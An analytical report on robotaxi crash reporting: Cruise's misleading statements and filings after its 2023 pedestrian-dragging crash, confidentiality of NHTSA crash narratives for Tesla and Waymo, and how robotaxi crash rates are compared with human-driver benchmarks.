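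At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in an internal chat channel with 77 employees that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. A 45-second video from nine cameras showing the dragging had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but nobody received an alert about it until 6:28. By then more than 100 people were in a crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

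The leaders decided not to correct Cruise's public statement. One participant recalled the argument that editing it would hurt Cruise's credibility. Well into that afternoon, the communications team kept showing reporters a video that ended around the moment of impact and telling them that the car had come to a complete stop. CNBC, ABC News and Engadget published versions of this account. Cruise stopped using the line on 13 October, after a company lawyer objected to it.

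This was probably the closest Cruise came to stating a plain falsehood in public. The words were literally true, since the car did stop for a twentieth of a second, but no reader would have understood them to mean such a brief stop. The communications team made an honest mistake when it drafted the line, but a few hours later senior members of the team knew enough to realise that the line was misleading.

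The public learned of the dragging from Forbes on 6 October. Aaron Peskin, a local politician, had told a Forbes reporter about it, and Cruise decided not to respond when the reporter asked for comment.

### What the officials saw

Cruise planned to be more open with officials than with the press. At each meeting on 3 October, its staff intended to play the full video and then answer questions, on the theory that officials would see what had happened without being told. According to notes from preparation for the NHTSA call, the deputy general counsel described the car's second movement as the biggest issue. The team had drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it.

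Nobody at NHTSA asked about the dragging, because the officials had not seen that part of the video. Wood played the video from his home computer at the 10:30 a.m. meeting, and it kept freezing or going blank. On one attempt he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. At some point either Wood or an official remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. The Cruise staff did not mention that the car had done that. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m., and the officials discovered the dragging when they watched it.

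Whether Cruise showed the California DMV the full video at their 11:30 a.m. meeting is still disputed. The DMV maintained that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise staff who attended said Wood had played the full version, again with connection problems, and an examination of his computer was inconclusive. Ten days later, Cruise showed the DMV a different video, taken from six cameras. A DMV official reportedly objected at once that this was not the one they had seen, and asked for the nine-camera view. This gives Cruise's account some support, because it fits with Wood having played the full version, though not necessarily all the way through.

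Even if the video had played without interruption, DMV officials might have missed the dragging. Some Cruise staff recalled officials looking away in shock after the Nissan hit the woman. Two people told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

The connection held and the video played much better at 3:30 p.m., when Cruise met San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Wood replayed the video, perhaps up to six times. When asked directly, Cruise's staff confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Two of the four Cruise employees at the meeting had never seen the full video, and both were startled when the car moved again. So the dragging was obvious to people who saw the whole recording clearly, but the city agencies had no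 power over Cruise's permits.

At about 12:30 p.m., a Cruise manager described the crash to the CPUC by phone, using talking points that left out the dragging. He later said that he had offered to show the video, but the CPUC analyst declared under oath that he had made no such offer. The CPUC requested information on 5 October, and Cruise took the full 14 days it had been given. Its written answer mentioned that the car had tried to pull out of the lane, but not that there was a woman underneath, which the CPUC had to learn from the attached video.

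### When an omission is false

On its report form, NHTSA asks for a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise filed its first report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending the video, and left out everything the car did after its first stop. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging had written the draft. Koopman noted that the deputy general counsel and the communications director both approved it. By then the deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the biggest issue. The reviewers changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her, but did not add the dragging.

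An update was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the woman's condition. One replied that there wasn't, referring only to her condition, but the paralegal thought the answer covered the incident too. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise filed this second report on 11 October and again omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel dates the report to 10 October and quotes it as stating that there were no updates since the first report. That statement could be defended as literally true, since Cruise had known about the dragging before it filed the first report.

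Cruise reported on 3 November that the car had pulled the woman forward. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits and General Motors had pressed the company to correct the record.

Some of Cruise's staff argued that the report was only meant to notify NHTSA of a crash, and that the agency already had the video. The second point has some force, because a company determined to hide the dragging from NHTSA is unlikely to have sent it proof an hour earlier. This is one reason Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. But the form explicitly asked for post-crash details, and nobody who read the report without the video would have suspected that the car had moved again.

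Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, reasoning that the omission made the report inaccurate and incomplete given what NHTSA had asked for. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

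The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier. Neither settles what Cruise's staff intended. The law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors. Cruise made its admission in a deal to avoid prosecution, so no jury weighed the evidence.

Whether an omission makes a report false depends partly on what the regulator asked. If NHTSA had asked only whether a crash occurred, Cruise's answer would have been complete. A request for "post-crash details" covers the dragging, but a careless or evasive company could still write a plausible answer that left it out. If NHTSA had asked a narrower question, such as whether the vehicle moved again after the impact, the paralegal would have had to find out or write something untrue.

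### What it cost Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It cited the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over at the meeting on 3 October. Koopman thought the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. The company could still test in California with safety drivers, but within days it paused driverless operations everywhere.

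| Date | Consequence | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends driverless permits | None |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall of 950 vehicles to change their behaviour after a collision | None |
| By mid-December 2023 | Chief executive resigns; 11 people involved in briefing regulators leave in all; Cruise announces it will cut 24% of its workforce | None |
| 2024 | Settlement with the injured woman | Reportedly $8 million to $12 million |
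| 2024 | Settlement with the CPUC | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA consent order | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department | $500,000 |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding Cruise's robotaxis | None |

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) gives the figure for the woman's settlement. Cruise initially offered the CPUC $75,000, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the final sum.

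NHTSA counts violations by the day. Cruise's first report was wrong for 31 days before the company corrected it, and the second for 23. At the current maximum of $27,874 a day, those 54 days come to about $1.5 million, which matches the fine and is far below the legal maximum of more than $139 million. The match may be a coincidence, since the consent order does not explain how the parties arrived at the fine. Even so, a daily penalty stays modest when a company corrects a serious omission within a month.

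The consent order also required Cruise to report its mileage, software updates, known traffic violations and safety benchmarks every 90 days for at least two years. As a penalty, Cruise had to give NHTSA mileage data that the agency does not normally collect from robotaxi companies. Cruise also had to amend four earlier reports, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, to add missing details about what its system had done.

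Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it as long as the company keeps to certain terms. Cruise's agreement was to last three years and required a safety compliance programme and annual reports. A month after the agreement, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The crash was therefore not the only reason for GM's exit, although the long suspension can't have helped Cruise compete. NHTSA later closed its defect investigation, noting that Cruise had recalled its vehicles and ceased operations.

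### Do penalties make reports honest?

The three official payments total $2,112,500, which is about $2,200 for each recalled car and between 18% and 26% of what the injured woman reportedly received. These fines were a minor expense for a company that had also lost its permits. Nobody has reliably estimated how much that loss cost Cruise, but it ended the company's driverless service in its home city and led to the nationwide pause and the redundancies.

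When a company could lose its permit, a small increase in the chance of discovery can encourage honest reporting as much as a far larger fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing its permit would cost a company $100 million and that an honest report carries a 30% risk of this. The expected cost of honesty is then $30 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 25% chance that the regulator finds out, withdraws the permit and imposes a $2.1 million fine, so silence is cheaper, with an expected cost of about $25.5 million. Making the fine ten times larger would raise the expected cost of silence to about $30.3 million, slightly more than that of honesty. Raising the chance of discovery from 25% to 30%, with the original fine, would have about the same effect.

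In a case like Cruise's, a regulator could also encourage honesty by being more lenient with companies that disclose promptly. Leniency has limits, because a car that drags a pedestrian may be too dangerous to keep on the road even if the company is candid about what happened.

The calculation also assumes that a company decides as a unit whether to be honest. At Cruise, the paralegal who wrote the first report did not know about the dragging, and some who did know thought the report didn't need to include it. A larger fine might have led Cruise to organise its reporting better beforehand, but it could not itself have given the paralegal the missing information. Quinn Emanuel addressed this problem more directly by recommending that a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or chief safety officer approve every crash report.

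Industry habits may also have played a part. Luu, who published a detailed outline of the Quinn Emanuel report, argued that Cruise's conduct was normal for a technology company and probably more open than that of most large ones. If that is right, companies used to choosing what they disclose may need to learn, before their first serious crash, what a safety regulator expects.

Officials' chance of discovering the dragging depended heavily on the video. NHTSA learned of the dragging from the video, and the DMV learned of it from another government agency. Without the video, officials would probably still have found out that the car had moved, though perhaps later, because there was a trail of blood on the road and bystanders had posted footage online. The morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer pointed out to colleagues that people could work out what had happened by comparing the point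 of impact with where the car ended up.

The car's own records, which Cruise controlled, showed that the car moved again because its software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side one. The blood and the bystanders' footage could not have shown this. After a crash with no witnesses and little physical evidence, such records may be all that investigators have.

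## What the public may see

NHTSA can demand records from a robotaxi company after a crash, but the public sees only part of what the company hands over. A company reports information when it gives it to a regulator, and the regulator publishes that information when it releases it to the public. A company discloses information when it makes it public itself, for instance on its website.

Information given to a regulator may not reach the public, and a company can publish information that it doesn't have to give the regulator. On 1 July 2025, soon after Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, NHTSA's defects office wrote to Tesla with questions about the service, including the size of the fleet. Tesla answered in meetings a few weeks later and asked NHTSA to keep the answers confidential. NHTSA put its questions online, but no public version of the answers was available, according to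 Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Waymo publishes its mileage on its website, although the crash-reporting order doesn't require it to report mileage to NHTSA.

### The three fields a company can hide

NHTSA publishes the crash reports as data files and updates them monthly. To protect privacy, it removes the last six digits of the vehicle identification number and gives only the month of the crash. Companies can claim that three other fields contain confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA does not accept claims for the rest of the form, because police reports and public crash databases generally contain the same kind of information.

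The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records but exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. NHTSA cites this case in its order and states that it gives companies no such assurance for the other fields.

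To claim confidentiality, a company ticks a box beside each field it wants to hide. For the software version or the design domain, the form blanks out the whole answer. In the narrative, the company must also bracket the words it considers confidential, and the public version replaces them with "REDACTED CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION". A company could, for example, describe how its car hit a metal chain and bracket only the clause explaining why the sensors missed it. If a company ticks the box but forgets the brackets, the claim is invalid and NHTSA could publish the full text. The company must also email NHTSA's lawyers a letter supporting the claim, a certificate, and copies of the report with and without the redactions.

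NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow, but a properly filed claim keeps the information hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on it. State governments can't see it either. When state transport departments raised the problem in 2026, NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from giving them confidential information. A state that wants the full account of a crash has to get it from the company or the police.

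### Tesla opens its robotaxi narratives

For most of its robotaxi service's first year, Tesla hid every crash narrative in full. It was the only company reporting ADS crashes to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Waymo, Zoox and others made detailed accounts public. Waymo's narrative of the Venice Boulevard crash, for example, showed that another car had hit the pedestrian and then the robotaxi. In February, Fortune (2026) could report how many crashes Tesla's robotaxis had been in, but not what happened in them.

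In May 2026 Tesla filed new versions of all 17 of its robotaxi reports without the confidentiality claims. Two of the narratives showed that a remote human operator had been driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* quotes one, in which the operator drove a robotaxi "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence". Tesla was still keeping its narratives public that autumn. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, about a robotaxi that "drove over a pothole at approximately 29MPH". The table shows how much a narrative can add to the fields that companies cannot hide.

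| Crash | What the other fields show | What the narrative adds |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | Hit a fixed object at 8 mph; minor injury | A remote operator had taken over and drove into a fence |
| Austin, July 2025 | Collision with an SUV at 2 mph; minor injury with hospital treatment | The SUV hit the robotaxi from behind as it crept forward; the safety monitor later reported pain |
| Dallas, September 2026 | Hit a fixed object; minor injury with hospital treatment | The object was a pothole; a rider alleged seeking medical care |

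Electrek's summaries of the 17 crashes give a more mixed picture than its conclusion that most were not the automated system's fault. Other road users ran into the robotaxi in eight crashes. In another eight, the robotaxi hit a fixed object, a kerb or a parked vehicle, and a remote operator was driving in two of these. The remaining crash involved a dog, which ran off afterwards.

### Tesla's driver-assistance reports stay closed

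Tesla was not as open about its Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had filed nearly 4,000 Level 2 crash reports, about 85% of the industry's total, and had hidden the narrative in 99.9% of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota hid almost none. So for more than four out of five reported Level 2 crashes, the public can't read the narrative. Tesla's large share of the reports does not show that its systems are more dangerous, because Tesla drivers probably use driver assistance for more miles than other drivers do.

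The reports still give the city, the vehicle and the time of the crash, which is often enough to find a match in local news. Lambert has been identifying some of the fatal crashes this way. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes one in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published a month later, reports three more matches. This method can show that driver assistance was in use in a particular crash, but not what the software did.

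The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the hidden information. Tesla argued that rivals could use it to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive. In April 2026 a federal judge largely agreed. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge found the narratives and version data confidential because releasing them would cause Tesla competitive harm. But the judge found that NHTSA had not shown such harm from revealing whether the cars were within their operational design domain. That field could help outsiders distinguish a system that failed on a road it was designed for from one that a driver used on the wrong road.

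So Tesla changed its practice in 2026, but only for robotaxis. NHTSA kept the same three exceptions when it decided in May to renew the order, and said it would continue to review companies' claims. In June the Office of Senator Markey (2026) released a letter in which Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked why NHTSA allowed Tesla to redact "all details" of its crashes. That was an exaggeration, since most of the form is public. Their better point was that the chief counsel seems to have the power to reject Tesla's claims but has not used it. After the April judgment, though, rejecting a claim over a Level 2 narrative would mean refusing protection that a court had just found justified.

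### Waymo's suit against the California DMV

Waymo has been more open than Tesla about individual crashes, but it has gone to court to protect information about how its service works. In January 2022 it sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's application for a driverless deployment permit. Someone had requested the application under the state's public records law, and the DMV had released a copy with Waymo's redactions. When the requester challenged the redactions, the DMV told Waymo it would need a court order to keep the passages hidden.

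They covered, among other things, how Waymo's cars handle certain driving conditions, when remote staff step in and how the company responds to collisions. Waymo argued that these were trade secrets and that releasing them would discourage companies from investing in the technology. In February a Sacramento court granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the DMV from releasing them while the case continued.

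Waymo's claim was easier to defend than a claim over a crash narrative. A general procedure for handling emergencies takes years of engineering to develop, and a rival could copy it. But the DMV relied on the application to decide whether Waymo's cars could carry the public without a driver, so the redactions made it harder for residents to judge that decision.

### What companies choose to disclose

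The Safety Impact Hub on Waymo's website compares the company's crash rates with estimates for human drivers. Its data files identify the corresponding NHTSA reports, so a researcher can look up the crashes behind a rate and read Waymo's account of each one, but the mileage comes only from Waymo.

Tesla has a safety page for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but outsiders have much less to check it against because the narratives of its Level 2 crashes are hidden. On this page, Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if the system was on within the five seconds before the crash. The senators criticised Tesla for using this window instead of NHTSA's 30 seconds. Tesla acknowledges on the page that a poor mobile connection or damage to the car's communication equipment can prevent it from recording an event.

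A company can choose what to put on such a page and how to count it, and it can change the method later. But it can be fined for leaving information out of a crash report to NHTSA. These pages are therefore most useful when readers can compare them with what the company had to report.

### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

Companies hold far more detailed information than they report, including sensor recordings of crashes and near misses. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 employees of autonomous vehicle companies who worked with such data every day. They asked how the companies managed and shared the data, what hindered them and how sharing could improve.

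One barrier was that the data reveal a lot about how a company builds its system. Preparing a useful set of crash recordings takes a lot of work, and the choices involved reflect the company's machine-learning models and infrastructure. Sharing was contentious even between teams within a company. The other was that the employees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage for their company, not as something that belonged to the public. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to sharing was a lack of incentive, more than a lack of tools.

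They proposed that companies, regulators and researchers work out which safety knowledge should be public. Companies could share dangerous road situations through a common simulator without revealing how their own software handles them. Universities could act as intermediaries, and funding could offset the cost of preparing the data.

Twelve interviews can reveal reasons an outsider might not think of, but they can't show how common those reasons are across the industry. The study is also mainly about detailed recordings. Its findings give companies a plausible reason to guard those recordings, but a weaker reason to hide a paragraph stating that a car hit a chain.

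### Should crash narratives be public?

Publication lets outsiders catch mistakes. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) pointed out that Tesla had contradicted itself about a crash in Austin. In the narrative, the robotaxi stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but another field listed the robotaxi's own movement as "Backing". NHTSA expects more than 9,000 new crash reports a year, so it could use the help even if, as a company might argue, it reads the full text anyway and can ask questions.

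Other companies may also learn from the narratives. In September 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin hit a metal chain as it turned into a car park, and in May 2026 another did the same in Dallas. A few sentences are enough to suggest a test, though they are no substitute for the sensor recordings. Unusual objects are worth testing. Sandhaus and colleagues cite research in which object-detection software scored only 12.8% on a measure of how many objects it finds, because its training data had too few unusual cases.

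Trade secrets are the main argument against publication. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asks NHTSA to withhold material from an investigation into the company's driver assistance, covering eight crashes. Tesla wrote that publishing the material would reveal what its software could do, what data its cars collected and how it investigated incidents. This concern is reasonable for technical files. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical data deserve protection, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. The 17 narratives that Tesla released support this distinction. As Electrek summarises them, they describe streets, speeds and collisions but reveal almost nothing about how the software works.

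The competitive harm Tesla described in court is hard to separate from the public's interest in crash reports, because if rivals could use the reports to judge how well Tesla's system works, so could its customers. Bad publicity may well reduce a company's sales, but that does not make the information a trade secret.

People can also misread what NHTSA publishes. The agency warns against comparing companies by their number of reports, since some have larger fleets or learn of more of their crashes. Publishing the narratives doesn't remove this risk. Tesla's crash reports cover only collisions, so every remote intervention in them ended in one, as Electrek observed. Electrek also acknowledged that nobody can calculate how often interventions end in collisions without knowing how often remote operators step in. But hiding the narratives makes misreading more likely, because readers then have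 only the number of crashes.

Companies may also be less candid if journalists and injured people's lawyers can read their reports. Publicity may already affect the wording. Tesla wrote that its remote operator in Houston had hit a "hidden" tree stump, which makes the mistake sound more excusable. But this was also the first report in which Tesla formally recorded that a remote operator was driving, and it did so after making its narratives public. Secrecy doesn't guarantee candour either. Cruise could have claimed confidentiality for its narrative in 2023, but it still left out the dragging.

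The concern about candour is stronger for information that companies share voluntarily, such as recordings of near misses, because they can stop sharing it. A university that collected the recordings and released only the general lessons might get more from companies than a regulator that published everything.

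## Counting crashes and comparing rates

Even a complete, truthful and public list of crashes would not show how safe robotaxis are, because it would leave out how far the cars had driven. In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a guide by a Texas injury lawyer, Reyes (2026) found 1,434 separate ADS crashes in NHTSA's file for June 2025 to July 2026. Waymo vehicles were involved in 1,200 of them, or 84%. But Waymo runs by far the largest fleet, so it could top the list even if its cars were the safest on the road.

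A count is the number of crashes. Exposure is the amount of use during which they occurred, usually measured in miles driven. Dividing the count by the exposure gives a rate, such as crashes per million miles. A human benchmark is the crash rate for human drivers in similar conditions, with crashes counted in a similar way.

A growing fleet can have more crashes even as its crash rate falls. An older figure on Waymo's Safety Impact Hub is 34 crashes in which an air bag deployed, over 71.1 million driverless miles. By the end of June 2026, the company had driven 271.3 million miles, and its table of such crashes adds up to 79. The count more than doubled, while the rate fell from 0.48 to 0.29 per million miles. The software may have improved, but the lower rate doesn't prove it, because Waymo also moved into new cities with different roads.

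### NHTSA's warnings about its data

NHTSA does not adjust its crash counts for exposure. The agency cautions that its data may not be statistically representative of all crashes, because some cars record and transmit far more data than others. It adds that first reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that companies have no duty to look for further details.

Duplicates are another problem. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), started with 1,692 records of ADS crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. These covered 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates and because Cruise and General Motors had both reported each Cruise crash. The researchers then removed about a quarter of the incidents because they had happened off public roads or with a human driving, or were hardly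 crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car.

Treating towing as an objective sign of severity would make robotaxi crashes look worse than they were. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 after which the other party's was. Robotaxis are usually the vehicle that gets hit, often while standing still, so damage alone can't explain the difference. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

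In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. A fall in the total after that date could come from the rule change alone. Crashes with an injury or a deployed air bag remained reportable, so they are a better basis for comparisons over time.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's newest figures, announced in September 2026, cover driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June. They include crashes regardless of fault. The last column of the table is calculated from Waymo's other figures.

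| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 79 |
| Air bag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% | 13 |

The biggest difference was at intersections, where Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. Rear-end crashes fell least, from an expected 169 to 88, and made up nearly half of Waymo's total.

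Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Crash rates vary within a county, so they gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor comparison for either city.

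Human and robotaxi crash rates must also use the same unit. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of 2.1 crashes per million miles, and comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with that number would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

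Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked. Police data don't count such vehicles as crashed either, so the exclusions are reasonable. However, they remove cases where a robotaxi caused two other cars to collide.

#### Crashes that humans don't report

NHTSA estimates that human drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises its injury benchmark to allow for this. If 68 of every 100 injury crashes are in the police data, the correction divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which increases it by 47%.

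Without the correction for underreporting, the injury benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The correction has a larger effect on the number of crashes avoided. In its September statement, Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, assuming one injured person per crash avoided. The uncorrected benchmark would give about 510. Some correction is clearly justified, but the national estimate may not fit Waymo's cities because, as the company acknowledges, underreporting may vary by location. Waymo made no correction for serious injuries or air bags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are on those measures.

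#### How certain the rates are

A low crash rate could partly be luck, so Waymo gives 95% confidence intervals, which it calculates by assuming that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. If three serious crashes occurred, the long-run average for the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Human drivers would be expected to have about 58 over that distance. Even 8.8 is 85% below 58, so luck is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

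The result for Atlanta is much weaker. Waymo had no serious crashes there, which appears on the hub as a 100% reduction, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance on average, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have none about 15% of the time.

These intervals account for chance, but not for errors in the benchmark. If the correction for unreported crashes is wrong, more driving will narrow the interval without making the estimate more accurate.

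#### How the method developed

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. The paper noted that this was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, which happen often, but that detecting differences in severe collisions takes far more miles. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver and reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or only about three crashes in all.

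The latest peer-reviewed study in the series covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025) divides crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was again at intersections, according to Jang. The newer figures on Waymo's website use the same methods, but journal reviewers have not checked each update.

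### Checks from insurers

The IIHS study is the best independent check so far. In it, three researchers read the companies' crash narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a famous company's name. They judged that 22% of the 736 remaining crashes were or might have been reportable.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below human drivers' in the same places and years. The Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The study is a preprint and covers driving only up to 2024.

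*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS also included crashes without injuries, and it used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the denser parts of the city where it drives most. Both differences could contribute to the gap, though neither source shows by how much.

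Insurance claims can be used to check crash rates without relying on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against its cars with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. A later study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

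The later study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. The reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer technology in human-driven cars accounts for little of the difference. Liability claims indicate responsibility better than crash reports do, because people usually claim against the party they think was at fault. But Waymo helped produce the study, and not everyone who could make a claim does.

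### Criticisms and replies

#### Waymo's control of the data

Waymo's employees did most of the research on Waymo's safety, though the company says anyone can repeat the calculations from its published data. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* gives a rough outside check. It reports 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or a deployed air bag between August 2025 and March 2026, when the cars probably drove more than 100 million miles. That is fewer than 0.8 per million miles, which is consistent with Waymo's own rate.

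Outsiders still depend on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of crashes. Jang tested how much such descriptions might matter by having a language model read the companies' narratives and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Narratives also left out facts that appeared elsewhere on the form. Of 512 crashes where the form listed a police agency, the model judged 240 not worth reporting to the police, nearly always because the narrative did not mention the police.

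The same framing could have led the IIHS researchers to underestimate the number of police-reportable crashes, even though they were people rather than a language model and also used the form's entries on injuries and air bags. The framing is much less of a problem for Waymo's injury and air bag rates, which rely mainly on those entries.

#### The average driver as a benchmark

The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating this average is too modest a goal, and that public transport would save more lives. Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to show the effect of its cars on roads as they are now. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would require an estimate of how many miles they drive, and no good estimate exists.

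Waymo could meet a stricter standard. Even if removing the worst drivers cut the injury benchmark in half, Waymo's rate would still be 64% below it. Professional drivers would be another useful benchmark, since robotaxis compete with them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human Uber drivers in San Francisco as a benchmark, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles in its pilot service there. Waymo says no public data currently allow the same comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

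#### Roads, weather and time of day

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets. Its freeway mileage was too small for a separate result, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't address the California DMV's concerns about freeway construction zones. Quartz (2026) also reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The benchmark matches where Waymo drives but not the time of day, and the five cities in the comparison get little snow. The figures therefore don't support predictions about crash rates on rural highways or in northern winters.

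#### Empty cars

Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty robotaxi, with nobody inside to injure. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

Waymo points out that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes with an air bag deployment in any vehicle were 82% less frequent than in the benchmark, the same reduction as for injuries. This is a strong reply because empty seats can't explain the reduction in air bag deployments.

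Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty, and total crashes could rise despite a low rate per mile if robotaxis drove much further than the cars they replaced. At Waymo's current rate, injuries would rise only if it drove more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced.

#### Failures without a crash

Streetsblog's other objection, that a crash rate leaves out robotaxis that pass stopped school buses, park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles, is harder to answer with better statistics. The federal reporting order leaves out the same behavior. Waymo's crash rate does count crashes in which someone hits one of its stalled cars, but the closed-lane incidents behind its November 2026 freeway recall would not have raised it.

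### Tesla's missing denominator

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a reliable crash rate for its robotaxis without knowing their mileage. According to Teoh and colleagues, operators other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, and IIHS concluded that it is impossible to know how often those companies' vehicles crash.

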